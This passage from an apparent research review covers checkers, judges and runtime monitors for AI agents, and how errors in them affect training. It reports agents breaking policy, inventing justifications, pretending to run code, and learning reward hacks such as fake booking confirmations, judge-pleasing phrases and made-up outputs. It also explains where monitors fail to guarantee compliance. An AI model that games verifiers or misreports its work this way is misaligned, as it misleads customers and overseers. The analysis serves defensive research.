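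| What the program checks | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted (average of 19 models) | Invalid solutions rejected (average of 19 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls and their arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or the resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The difference probably arises partly because a function call can take only a few valid forms, while an agent can usually reach an acceptable final state by many routes. The tasks in each row also come from different benchmarks, so the kind of check may not be the only cause.

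The software around the model also mattered. All 19 models ran in the same agent program, Pi. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code instead, its score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest in the study. All four GPT models that ran in OpenAI's Codex scored lower than they had in Pi, with GPT-5.6-sol falling from 52.9 to 26.2. The set-ups also differed in their prompts and reasoning settings, so these results don't show which part of the software was responsible.

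### Programs that reject everything

In the records of nine models, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution for their task, valid or not. These programs also make a model look better at catching bad work, because they reject all the invalid solutions.

GPT-6-astra wrote several additional sets of 222 programs for the study. In one set, it mostly wrote either good verifiers or useless ones. Seventy-five of the programs rejected everything. The whole set accepted 64% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones, which implies that the other 147 programs accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones.

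This is partly encouraging, because one solution known to be correct is enough to expose a program that rejects everything. Without one, a developer may not notice the problem, since an agent could fail a task 50 times in a row either because the task is too hard for it or because the program rejects every attempt.

#### How one missing tool caused nine false rejections

GPT-6-astra wrote the bank-card program that rejected all nine valid solutions. The program's list of permitted tools left out a query about past disputes, even though the model could see that query in the list of available tools. The query only reads data, but the program classed it as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and failed every solution without running any of them. Comparing the database before and after each attempt would have been a better way to find unrelated changes, since a query doesn't change the database.

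The model's own trial solution didn't use the query. The program also failed that solution because it couldn't replay it, since the model had used up its allowance for running actions in the environment. The model acknowledged that it hadn't finished testing but submitted the program.

#### Why self-tests miss these mistakes

Yin and colleagues traced false rejections by 16 checking programs to requirements that weren't in the task. For eight of the programs, the model never got a correct solution to pass. For the other eight, a correct solution passed, but the model had tried only solutions that met the unnecessary requirement. The researchers chose these programs to explain particular failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

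A model wrote a program to check a fix to database queries in Django. The program rejected any change to files that control how tests run, and to any file called `__init__.py`. The model tested it with a fix in `query.py`, and the test passed. But Django also keeps ordinary code in `__init__.py` files, and all four valid solutions changed one of them, so the program rejected them all. In another run, the same model wrote a program that protected the test files and allowed changes to any other source file. That program accepted all four valid solutions. Both programs rejected all ten invalid ones, so the extra restriction had no benefit here.

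A successful self-test can therefore be poor evidence that a checking program works. GPT-5.6-sol wrote two programs to check solutions to a task about cancelling bookings. One passed its self-tests but then rejected all seven valid solutions, because it required a field format that the task didn't specify. The other accepted all seven, even though its self-test had failed to run. Both programs rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

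More reasoning didn't solve the problem. In Pi, raising GPT-6-astra's effort from low to high improved its score by only 0.5 points. At high effort, it used all 20 of its allowed executions on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, compared with 4 tasks at low effort. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some executions for testing the finished program, tracing each requirement back to the task, and trying a solution that differs in a way the task permits. They didn't test this advice.

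Giving the model a correct solution would help reduce false rejections, but finding out whether its checker accepts wrong answers requires testing it on some. Scale AI's model-written checkers had all accepted a reference answer, yet they also accepted documents with a crucial number wrong.

### Veritas

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve model-written verifiers by changing the model's instructions and materials rather than the model itself. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

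**Veritas tells the model exactly what evidence the program will receive.** The model writes the program before any agent has attempted the task, so it could easily rely on evidence that won't exist. For a customer-service task, the evidence is the conversation and the database before and after it. For a command-line task, it is only the files that the agent leaves behind. If the database can settle a question, it takes precedence over the conversation. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the model should leave it unchecked instead of inventing a substitute.

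A refund task might not mention that the agent has to confirm the refund with the customer first. Veritas therefore gives the model a searchable library of 19,603 rules and other entries from finance, law, airlines and banking. The model uses the library only if the program will be able to read the conversation, and it should select only the rules that apply.

The nine principles for writing checks include judging results rather than methods, failing an agent that does nothing, using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and always delivering a program that loads.

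The evidence statement changed the result in a banking task where the agent had to verify a customer's identity. Plain OpenCode's program accepted either a verification record in the database or a conversation in which the customer gave personal details, so it passed an attempt with no verification record. The Veritas program required the record and correctly failed the attempt.

#### How much Veritas helps

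Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the benchmarks' official checkers using Cohen's kappa, and counted a missing verdict as a wrong one. They first audited the official checkers and left out tasks and attempts where they found the checkers unreliable. Every system in the table used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
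| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas's improvement over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench is large, but its lead over Claude Code, the best ordinary agent there, is less certain. The lead is 0.06, and two runs of Claude Code with identical settings differed by 0.08. Adding the same three components to Claude Code lowered its kappa on τ²-bench from 0.73 to 0.69 but raised it on Terminal-Bench from 0.24 to 0.59. Much of the Terminal-Bench gain came from Claude Code delivering programs it had previously failed to deliver.

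Results also depended on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas did better than the model vendor's coding agent on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol, Codex did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks with enough programs to compare. On the fourth, τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-sol delivered none of the 47 banking programs when run in Veritas and only two when run in Codex.

Removing the authoring principles lowered kappa on τ²-bench the most, from 0.79 to 0.25, well below plain OpenCode. Removing the rule library lowered it to 0.47, and removing the evidence statement lowered it to 0.73. Without the principles, the model used the library and the evidence statement to write more checks, which rejected more correct work.

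The library's contribution may be specific to this test. In one task, a customer with silver status buys a basic economy ticket and wants to use her full free baggage allowance. The model writing the program couldn't see the airline's policy. Without the library, Claude Code looked through old bookings, found no basic economy passenger with a bag, and wrongly concluded that the allowance was zero. With the library, it found a rule about silver members in a different ticket class and correctly guessed one bag. That rule came from another τ²-bench airline task. A company could give the model its baggage policy directly.

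#### Mostly false rejections again

Veritas still rejected good work. On Terminal-Bench, its programs accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions. They failed an agent that did nothing in 32 of the 33 tasks, and they rejected 89% of the unsuccessful attempts that the researchers created by cutting short or damaging a reference solution. Across all types of attempt, seven received no verdict, so missing programs can explain at most seven of the 18 reference solutions that were not accepted.

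Other research has found the same pattern in tests for code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a project in which models wrote tests to replace ones that accepted bad code. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference solution.

A program can avoid false rejections by checking less, but then it may accept wrong answers. In a Terminal-Bench task about proteins, an agent has to predict which positions in six sequences have an unnamed feature. Two vendors' coding agents wrote programs that required an exact match to a guessed answer. The guesses were wrong, so the programs rejected the reference solution. The Veritas programs checked the format and whether each position contained the amino acid cysteine, and they judged all seven test cases correctly. But the six wrong cases had a missing or damaged answer file. A real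 agent that chose the wrong cysteines would probably pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones.

### Dividing the criteria between code and a judge

When a program can't check a requirement, a model judge may be able to. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI start from a human-written rubric. They convert every criterion that code can check accurately, such as a count or a file format, into code and leave the rest to a judge. Before using a converted check, they run it on a defective document to confirm that the score falls.

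They favour code where possible because their judge gave different scores to identical copies of the same work. Checking exact criteria in code limits this random variation to the part of the score that needs judgment, but it doesn't make the judge more consistent there.

Shi and colleagues report that the programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed, so they rarely rejected something the judge had accepted. That figure doesn't measure how often the programs accepted items the judge had rejected, which would be the more worrying error if the programs are too lenient.

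The judge also needs complete evidence. Scale's judge gave a reference memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared its input had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. It still marked the chart criteria as correct, while noting that it couldn't verify them. After Scale added a model that could read the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. The new setup also caught a chart in which an agent had drawn a loss as a gain.

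Combining many criteria can count the same success several times. In one task, an agent had to turn a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. The scoring gave credit for the same figures in all three, so the agent could earn points three times by copying one correct answer. Scale merged the repeated criteria and recalculated the results from the agent's own work instead of relying mainly on comparing them with a reference file.

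Someone still has to decide which criteria to convert. Scale starts with human-written rubrics, while Rhodes's COVER procedure has models propose a division and then tests the resulting checks. The right division can also depend on the kind of work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, uses tests for general coding, rubrics for web page design, users' responses for everyday requests, and a verifier agent for long tasks. The team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep revising their chosen combination.

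### Hard gates and graded scores

After scoring the criteria, a developer has to turn them into one result. A hard gate multiplies the graded score by 1 if the work meets every essential criterion and by 0 if it doesn't:

final score = gate × graded score

With the headline figure as a gate, the financial memo that scored 95% despite getting that figure wrong would score 0.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, uses a gate when the task is to make a program faster. The reward is c × v, where each term is either 0 or 1. The first term, c, is 1 if the program still produces correct outputs, including from functions that the agent sped up in earlier steps. The second, v, is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of the reference solution. An agent that makes the program fast but wrong therefore gets no reward. Scale instead recommends combining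 gates with graded scores.

False rejections do more damage when a check is used as a gate. If a check wrongly fails one of the memo's 20 criteria, the score drops by 5 points when the criteria are averaged, but it drops to zero if that criterion is a gate. Gates are therefore best suited to essential facts that code can check very reliably, and a judge that can give identical copies different scores would be a poor gate.

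A gate also removes the partial credit that helps an agent learn, because an agent that gets one essential figure wrong would receive the same reward as one that did nothing. Developers can avoid this by using the gate only for the pass verdict and training on the graded score, but then the memo with the wrong figure still earns a reward of 95%. A compromise is to cap the reward when an essential criterion fails, so that the agent gets some credit for progress but much less than for a correct memo.

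#### Weaker ways to anchor a judge

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) applies a related idea to mathematics by anchoring a model's graded scores to a rule-based verdict on correctness. A strict rule can reject a correct formula because of its formatting, while the model o3, as a judge, gave credit for partly correct sets of answers. The combination keeps the rule's stricter standard and uses the model's scores to distinguish harder cases.

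A developer can also take a weighted average of a judge's score and a rule-based score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this to train a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent. Both scores have a maximum of 25, and the judge's score gets nine times the weight. The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions because they raised the judge's score. The Qwen Team credits the rule-based score with limiting this, but the team also changed the judge's instructions and what the judge could read.

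If the ratio is a simple weighting, the rule is a weak safeguard. A wrong prediction that got full marks from the judge would still receive 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0 = 22.5 points out of 25, whereas a gate would give it none. The team had rule-based checks for only some of its data, so it couldn't have used a gate everywhere.

### Rules first, then a model

Developers can also use a model as a second opinion. In the most common arrangement, a program checks each answer first, and a model reviews only those the program rejects. An answer passes if either accepts it. The model can therefore correct the program's false rejections but not its false acceptances, and it adds a false acceptance whenever it passes a wrong answer.

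*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on mathematics, where it works well. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules missed about 14% of correct answers on average. Many of the missed answers were written in a different but equivalent form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

The models' task was harder than the rules', because only about 17% of the answers the rules rejected were correct. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted about half of these correct answers, but about a third of all the answers it accepted were wrong. More than 98% of the answers accepted by either the rules or the model were still right, because the rules had accepted most of them. When Huang and colleagues trained a model using the combination, it averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 using the rules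 alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

According to Gupta and Joshi, a similar system called TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. They note that its developers didn't report how many wrong answers it accepts, and accepting wrong answers is the main risk of this arrangement. A model in training can also learn to produce answers that fool the second checker, so the checker's accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough to show that it is safe to use.

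#### Why the order matters for agents

Agent tasks are less favourable than mathematics because agents often fail and their work is harder to judge. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts. A program passes 27 of the 40 successes and 3 of the 60 failures. A judge accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures, and its errors are independent of the program's.

| Arrangement | Successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passes that are right |
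|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 27 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 90% |
| Judge reviews the program's rejections | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 80% |
| Judge reviews the program's passes | 19 of 40 | 0.3 of 60 | 98% |

Reviewing the rejections recovers 9 successes but also passes 6 failures. With a weaker agent that succeeds in only 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge recovers about 23 successes but passes about 86 failures, and the share of passes that are right falls from 60% to 41%. Real judges may do worse, because the attempts a program rejects include many near misses.

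Having the judge review the passes makes more sense when the program is too lenient, as with coding tests that accept incomplete fixes. It can remove false acceptances, though it will also reject some good work. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of error before choosing an order.

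Model-written programs usually reject too much, which seems a good reason to have a judge review their rejections. If a program rejects everything, though, the judge reviews every attempt and the combined verdict is always the judge's. About a third of GPT-6-astra's programs in the set described above rejected everything. A developer who doesn't notice such programs would think that two verifiers were checking each attempt when only the judge affected the verdict.

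Using a judge to repair the program, as Wei and colleagues did for OpenComputer, avoids some of these problems. The finished programs score new attempts without a judge, which avoids its running cost and random variation. A developer can start these repairs only once agents have tried the task, because until then there are no attempts to compare.

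## How can an agent's conduct be checked, and not only its result?

To check an agent's conduct, a verifier has to look at what happened during the attempt and in what order. τ-bench's checker checks neither, so it passes an agent that refunds Mei Davis's water bottle before she agrees, even though the policy requires her agreement first. If she then said no, the refund would already have gone through.

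### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often τ-bench passes attempts with faults like this. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then read the policy, the expected solution and the full record of each attempt. It judged whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A "clean" pass in the table has no fault on any of these six points.

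| Model | Retail: all passes | Retail: clean passes | Airline: all passes | Airline: clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On retail tasks, Mistral had more passes than Kimi but fewer clean ones.

These figures count false statements as well as forbidden actions, so they overstate the share of passes with a forbidden action. Only 24–35% of the faults in the airline passes were actions that broke the policy, and many of the others were wrong statements about the policy or the customer's data. An agent that misquotes a baggage rule misleads the customer, but it doesn't break procedure the way the early refund does.

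Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed about 94% of the flags. False alarms are therefore a minor problem, but checking flagged attempts can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own attempts.

Agents could usually have done such tasks without breaking a rule. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models each made up to four attempts per task on 644 tasks. On 86% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded without exceeding the agent's authority, although the average rate of such successes was only 34%. On another 5%, every successful attempt exceeded that authority.

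Many violations are omissions. *MANTRA* (2026) generates formal checks from procedure manuals and applies them to six models on 285 tasks. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent never made a call that the procedure depended on.

### Rules about the order of events

In plain words, the refund rule is that the agent must not refund an item until the customer has confirmed that refund. Linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express this in a form that a program can check. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use its "weak until" operator, W, for a travel rule that forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance. The refund rule has the same form:

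¬refund(x) W confirmed(x)

Here ¬ means "not" and x is a particular item. The formula forbids refunding x until the customer confirms the refund, or permanently if the customer never does. An ordinary "until" would also require the confirmation to arrive eventually, so it would wrongly fail a conversation in which Mei decides to keep the bottle. Because the formula applies to each item separately, Mei's confirmation for the bottle doesn't permit a refund for the office chair.

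A monitor is a program that reads the events in order and checks them against the rule. For each item, this monitor only needs to store whether confirmation is pending, confirmation has been received, or the rule has been violated.

| Step | Event | Monitor's state for the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | Waiting |
| 2 | The agent tells Mei both amounts | Waiting |
| 3 | The agent refunds the bottle | **Violated: the monitor fires** |
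| 4 | Mei agrees to return the bottle | Violated |
| 5 | The agent tells Mei the refund is complete | Violated |

Mei's agreement at step 4 comes too late to satisfy the rule. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, the monitor would never fire, even though the final database would be identical. A monitor that can block actions would check the refund at step 3 before it ran and stop it. The state would stay at "waiting", and the agent could try again after Mei agreed.

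Other rules require an action instead of forbidding one. For example, the shop might want a receipt for every refund:

G(refund(x) → F receipt(x))

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so every refund must be followed by a receipt at some point. A monitor can't find a violation of this rule during the run, because the agent may still send the receipt. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore tests such rules only once the run has ended. Anand and colleagues instead prevent the agent from ending the task while it has an unfinished duty, and tell it which step would help. This is more useful for omissions than blocking wrong actions, which doesn't make an agent perform a missing one.

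### Before, during or after the attempt

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. Fifteen check a plan before the agent acts, eight check each action as the agent proposes it, and six analyse the finished record. The other nine do not check at any particular moment.

Checking a plan can prevent every violation in it, but the verifier needs the whole plan in advance, and agents usually choose their next step after seeing the result of the last one. A monitor can check improvised actions, but only without information about what the agent will do later. An audit can use the complete record, but it comes too late to stop an action such as a refund.

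The evidence behind the field's main claims is thin. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine of these claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research, and rated it "very low" for seven, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. When the researchers repeated the search for their review, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) combines a plan check with a monitor. The agent writes its plan as a flow chart whose branches depend on what its tools return, and a program called Dafny checks whether any path could break a rule. In one plan, the agent would look up a flight reservation and cancel it if the customer had booked within the past 24 hours. Dafny rejected this plan before the agent acted, because the policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip.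 The agent can revise a rejected plan up to eight times.

An agent can still depart from an approved plan. On 50 airline tasks, when plans were checked but no monitor was used, there were 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that apply while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is that the agent is about to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for approval. The system can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The refund rule could look like this:

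```
rule @confirm_refund
trigger Refund
check !customer_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Someone also has to write customer_confirmed, a function that searches the conversation for Mei's agreement, and the rule is only as reliable as that function.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on agents that carry out household tasks, write code and drive cars. The household agent carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions without rules, depending on the hazard, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. The driving agent obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the results don't show how well the rules would handle hazards nobody had described.

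The coding agent tried to run a program in response to 422 of 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate above 90%, which matches their counts if one excludes two kinds of fault that the agent's programs did not contain. They inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so about one in six interruptions was unnecessary. Testing a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents spent 10 to 25 seconds on a task.

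### Auditing with a checklist

Some procedures are easier to describe as a list of questions than as formulas. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the language-processing conference EACL, proposes a compliance checklist for every benchmark task. After the agent attempts the task, a model judge reads the full record, including the tool calls, and answers each question yes or no. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and important questions can count for more.

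The test covered 20 research tasks with 133 questions in total. One task was to add up the points scored by drivers over 28 at a Formula 1 race, which the agent first had to identify from something Kimi Räikkönen said at the previous race. GPT-4.1 found the right total but scored 84 out of 100, because it did the addition itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the wrong total. The model o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, chose the wrong race and only pretended to run code.

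The compliance score measures something different from accuracy. On 15 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 had an average score of 83 but got only 53% of the answers right. The judge agreed with human annotators on at least 94% of the questions, although 20 tasks are too few to establish how well the method works in general.

GPT-4.1's lost points also show how a checklist can be too strict. The Universal Verifier bases its process score on what the user asked for, whereas this checklist rewards following a protocol written by the evaluator. The user wanted a total and had no reason to care how the agent added five numbers. A hospital might reasonably require an agent to use an approved calculator for drug doses, but that rule would come from the hospital's policy. Gritta and colleagues recommend the method mainly for such critical applications and say that checklists should allow more than one path to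 the answer.

### What a monitor guarantees

A monitor that blocks every violation guarantees that the rule, as written, holds for the events the monitor observes. If the agent can also issue refunds through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, the guarantee doesn't apply to those refunds. The refund formula also doesn't limit the number of refunds, so once Mei has confirmed, an agent could refund the same bottle twice without violating the formula.

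In He and colleagues' main result, Soteria had no violations on 207 tasks with any of four models, but they counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so it could hardly have had any. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes the general point that results under such a monitor measure whether its rules are correct, not whether the agent is obedient. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found that some of their rules were wrong and others were missing, and fixed these errors. With the earlier rules, a monitor could have reported perfect compliance while allowing breaches of the policy.

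#### Translating a policy into rules

A formula written by a model can pass a syntax check and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. About 96% of its translations were valid, but only 25% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34%. Current models are much stronger, and the test used planning problems instead of company policies, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rate.

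People can review the formulas. For Soteria, a model drafted the formulas and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. The researchers later found errors, which suggests that even a careful review can miss some.

Anand and colleagues automate more of the review. One model translates the manual into formulas, and another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the formulas' results, and the models revise their work until the labels and results match or the attempts run out. The researchers acknowledge that a match is evidence of a correct translation but doesn't prove it, since both models could misread the manual in the same way.

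A vague policy can also lead to a rule that is far too broad. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to turn "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule, the resulting rule banned all pouring, so the household agent couldn't water a plant.

#### Events that need interpretation

A formula can specify the order of events, but checking it requires deciding whether each event occurred. The travel manual in *MENTOR* allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason. A monitor can require a reason before the booking, but deciding whether a message contains a real one takes judgment. The researchers therefore use a language model to label messages and tool results written in ordinary language. The monitor applies its rules exactly, but an incorrect label can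 still lead it to the wrong verdict.

The same problem affects the refund rule. If Mei replies "OK, and what about the chair?", she may be agreeing to the refund or just acknowledging the amount. The shop could avoid this ambiguity by showing her a confirmation button, because software can record a click reliably. The agent must not be able to press the button itself, because a click would then be poor evidence of her consent, like a consent field that the agent can fill in.

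### Blocking too much

An agent whose action is blocked may find a permitted way to finish the task, or it may get stuck. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on τ-bench while a language model reviewed each action. In one setting, the reviewer intercepted 94% of rule-breaking actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

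This study's results don't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, though Dantas and colleagues list it as evidence for that. Without a reviewer, the agents were already very poor at following the rules, completing only 0–2.6% of tasks without a violation. With a reviewer that knew the policy, this share stayed the same in one of the four combinations of model and domain and rose slightly in the other three. The clearest drawback of the reviews was that attempts used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

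Blocking an action can even help an agent succeed, if the action would have made the final state wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four small programs that check the database before an airline agent changes it. With these programs, GPT-4o mini's success rate on τ²-bench rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. The benchmark's own checker scored the final states, so the improvement doesn't depend on the researchers' rules being right.

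Almost all the gain came from one program, which blocks cancellations that the policy forbids. It was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another of the four programs was right only 5% of the time, so a developer needs to measure each program's accuracy separately. The programs added little on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes.

How a monitor responds to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models with a monitor that blocks a call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. Compliance improved for five models. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Four models did worse under it than under the lenient monitor or no monitor, because they had no chance to recover. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, but a monitor that allows repeated calls can't guarantee compliance.

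Soteria helps a blocked agent by showing it the remaining steps of its plan. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of airline tasks (52% without a violation). With Soteria, it completed 88%, all without a violation, but the cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, however, Claude completed 30% without a monitor (12% without a violation) and 19% with Soteria. One of the rules for these tasks requires the agent to read back every file it writes. On these tasks, Soteria is an improvement for an operator who considers such rules essential, but an operator who considers them optional would lose more than a third of the completed work.

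## What happens when a faulty verifier is used for training?

During training, a wrong verdict changes how the agent behaves as well as how it scores. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an agent that operates computers, describes a typical use of verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt by its final state. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from the task, so a program that rejects every attempt wastes them all. Developers can also keep only the attempts that pass and train a model to imitate them.

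### Random errors

Suppose an agent's true success rate is p. The verifier accepts a share a of its failures and rejects a share b of its successes, and these errors don't depend on how the agent went about the task. A success then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a failure earns a:

expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The first term, a, is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels out when training compares attempts. The factor 1 − a − b is the gap between the average rewards for success and failure. Errors narrow this gap and weaken the signal, but successes still earn more on average as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the verdicts contain no information. If a + b is above 1, failures earn more than successes on average, so training makes the agent worse.

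For example, a verifier that accepts 5% of failures and rejects 32.5% of successes keeps 62.5% of the signal. If the agent's true success rate rises from 40% to 50%, its average reward rises from 30% to about 36%.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this threshold for a common training method and tested it on a small model that writes Python. When they added random errors to the verdicts, the model improved if a + b was below 1 and got worse if it was above 1. In their theory, errors below the threshold slow learning without changing the final result. But developers stop training at some point, so slower learning can mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that a model scored 20.8 when trained without errors. When a + b was 0.7, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances.

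Training can tolerate a lot of random error in some conditions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts. Without reversals, the average score was 89.0%. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

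Reversing all the rewards in a group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the correct groups outnumber the reversed ones. Errors scattered within groups seemed to do more damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of whole groups, the final score was 88%, compared with about 86% when they reversed 10% of individual attempts and about 85% when they reversed 10% of test results. The damage also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of its questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

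### Correcting the reward for an agent

Most research on noisy rewards uses mathematics or short programs. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the same equation to agents that operate desktop computers. Their judge, a small vision-language model, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated its error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes, then replaced each raw verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with a corrected reward:

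corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 10% and b is 20%, a pass gives a reward of about 1.29 and a fail about −0.14. Over many verdicts, a true success averages 1 and a true failure averages 0, the same as with a perfect judge. The table shows the agents' success rates when Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate model for each operating system.

| Reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
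|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts helped, which fits the theory. The benefit of the correction is harder to explain, because the formula gives the same reward to a deserved pass and an undeserved one. It mainly widens the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail, which can have much the same effect as taking larger training steps, so a developer might get some of the improvement by increasing the step size instead. Sumyk and Kosovan also assume that the judge's error rates stay roughly constant, but acknowledge that these rates may change as the agent learns.

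### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

An agent can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn a behaviour that the verifier always accepts by mistake. Suppose an agent's ordinary attempts to book a table succeed 30% of the time. In 1% of attempts, it makes no booking and writes a false confirmation, which the verifier always accepts. The verifier makes no other mistakes.

A false confirmation earns a reward of 1 every time, while an ordinary attempt earns 0.3 on average. Training therefore makes false confirmations more common. The table shows what happens if they rise from 1% to 90% of attempts while the agent's ordinary attempts get no better or worse.

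| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a false confirmation | 1% | 90% |
| Average reward | 31% | 93% |
| True success rate | 30% | 3% |
| Failures that the judge accepts (a) | 1.4% | 93% |

The judge looks excellent at the start, and a + b stays below 1 throughout. The agent still gets worse because a is an average over all failures, so it doesn't show that one kind of failure is always rewarded. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

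Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this kind of error by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They added one deliberate fault at a time to a correct checker. One version accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

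The words led to different habits. A model can start with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, so under that fault the model kept much of its ability, but training gave it little pressure to improve further. Under the "python" fault, the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how common the habit was at the start and whether responses with that habit were otherwise better or worse than average. Habits that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and usually died out if they were rare.

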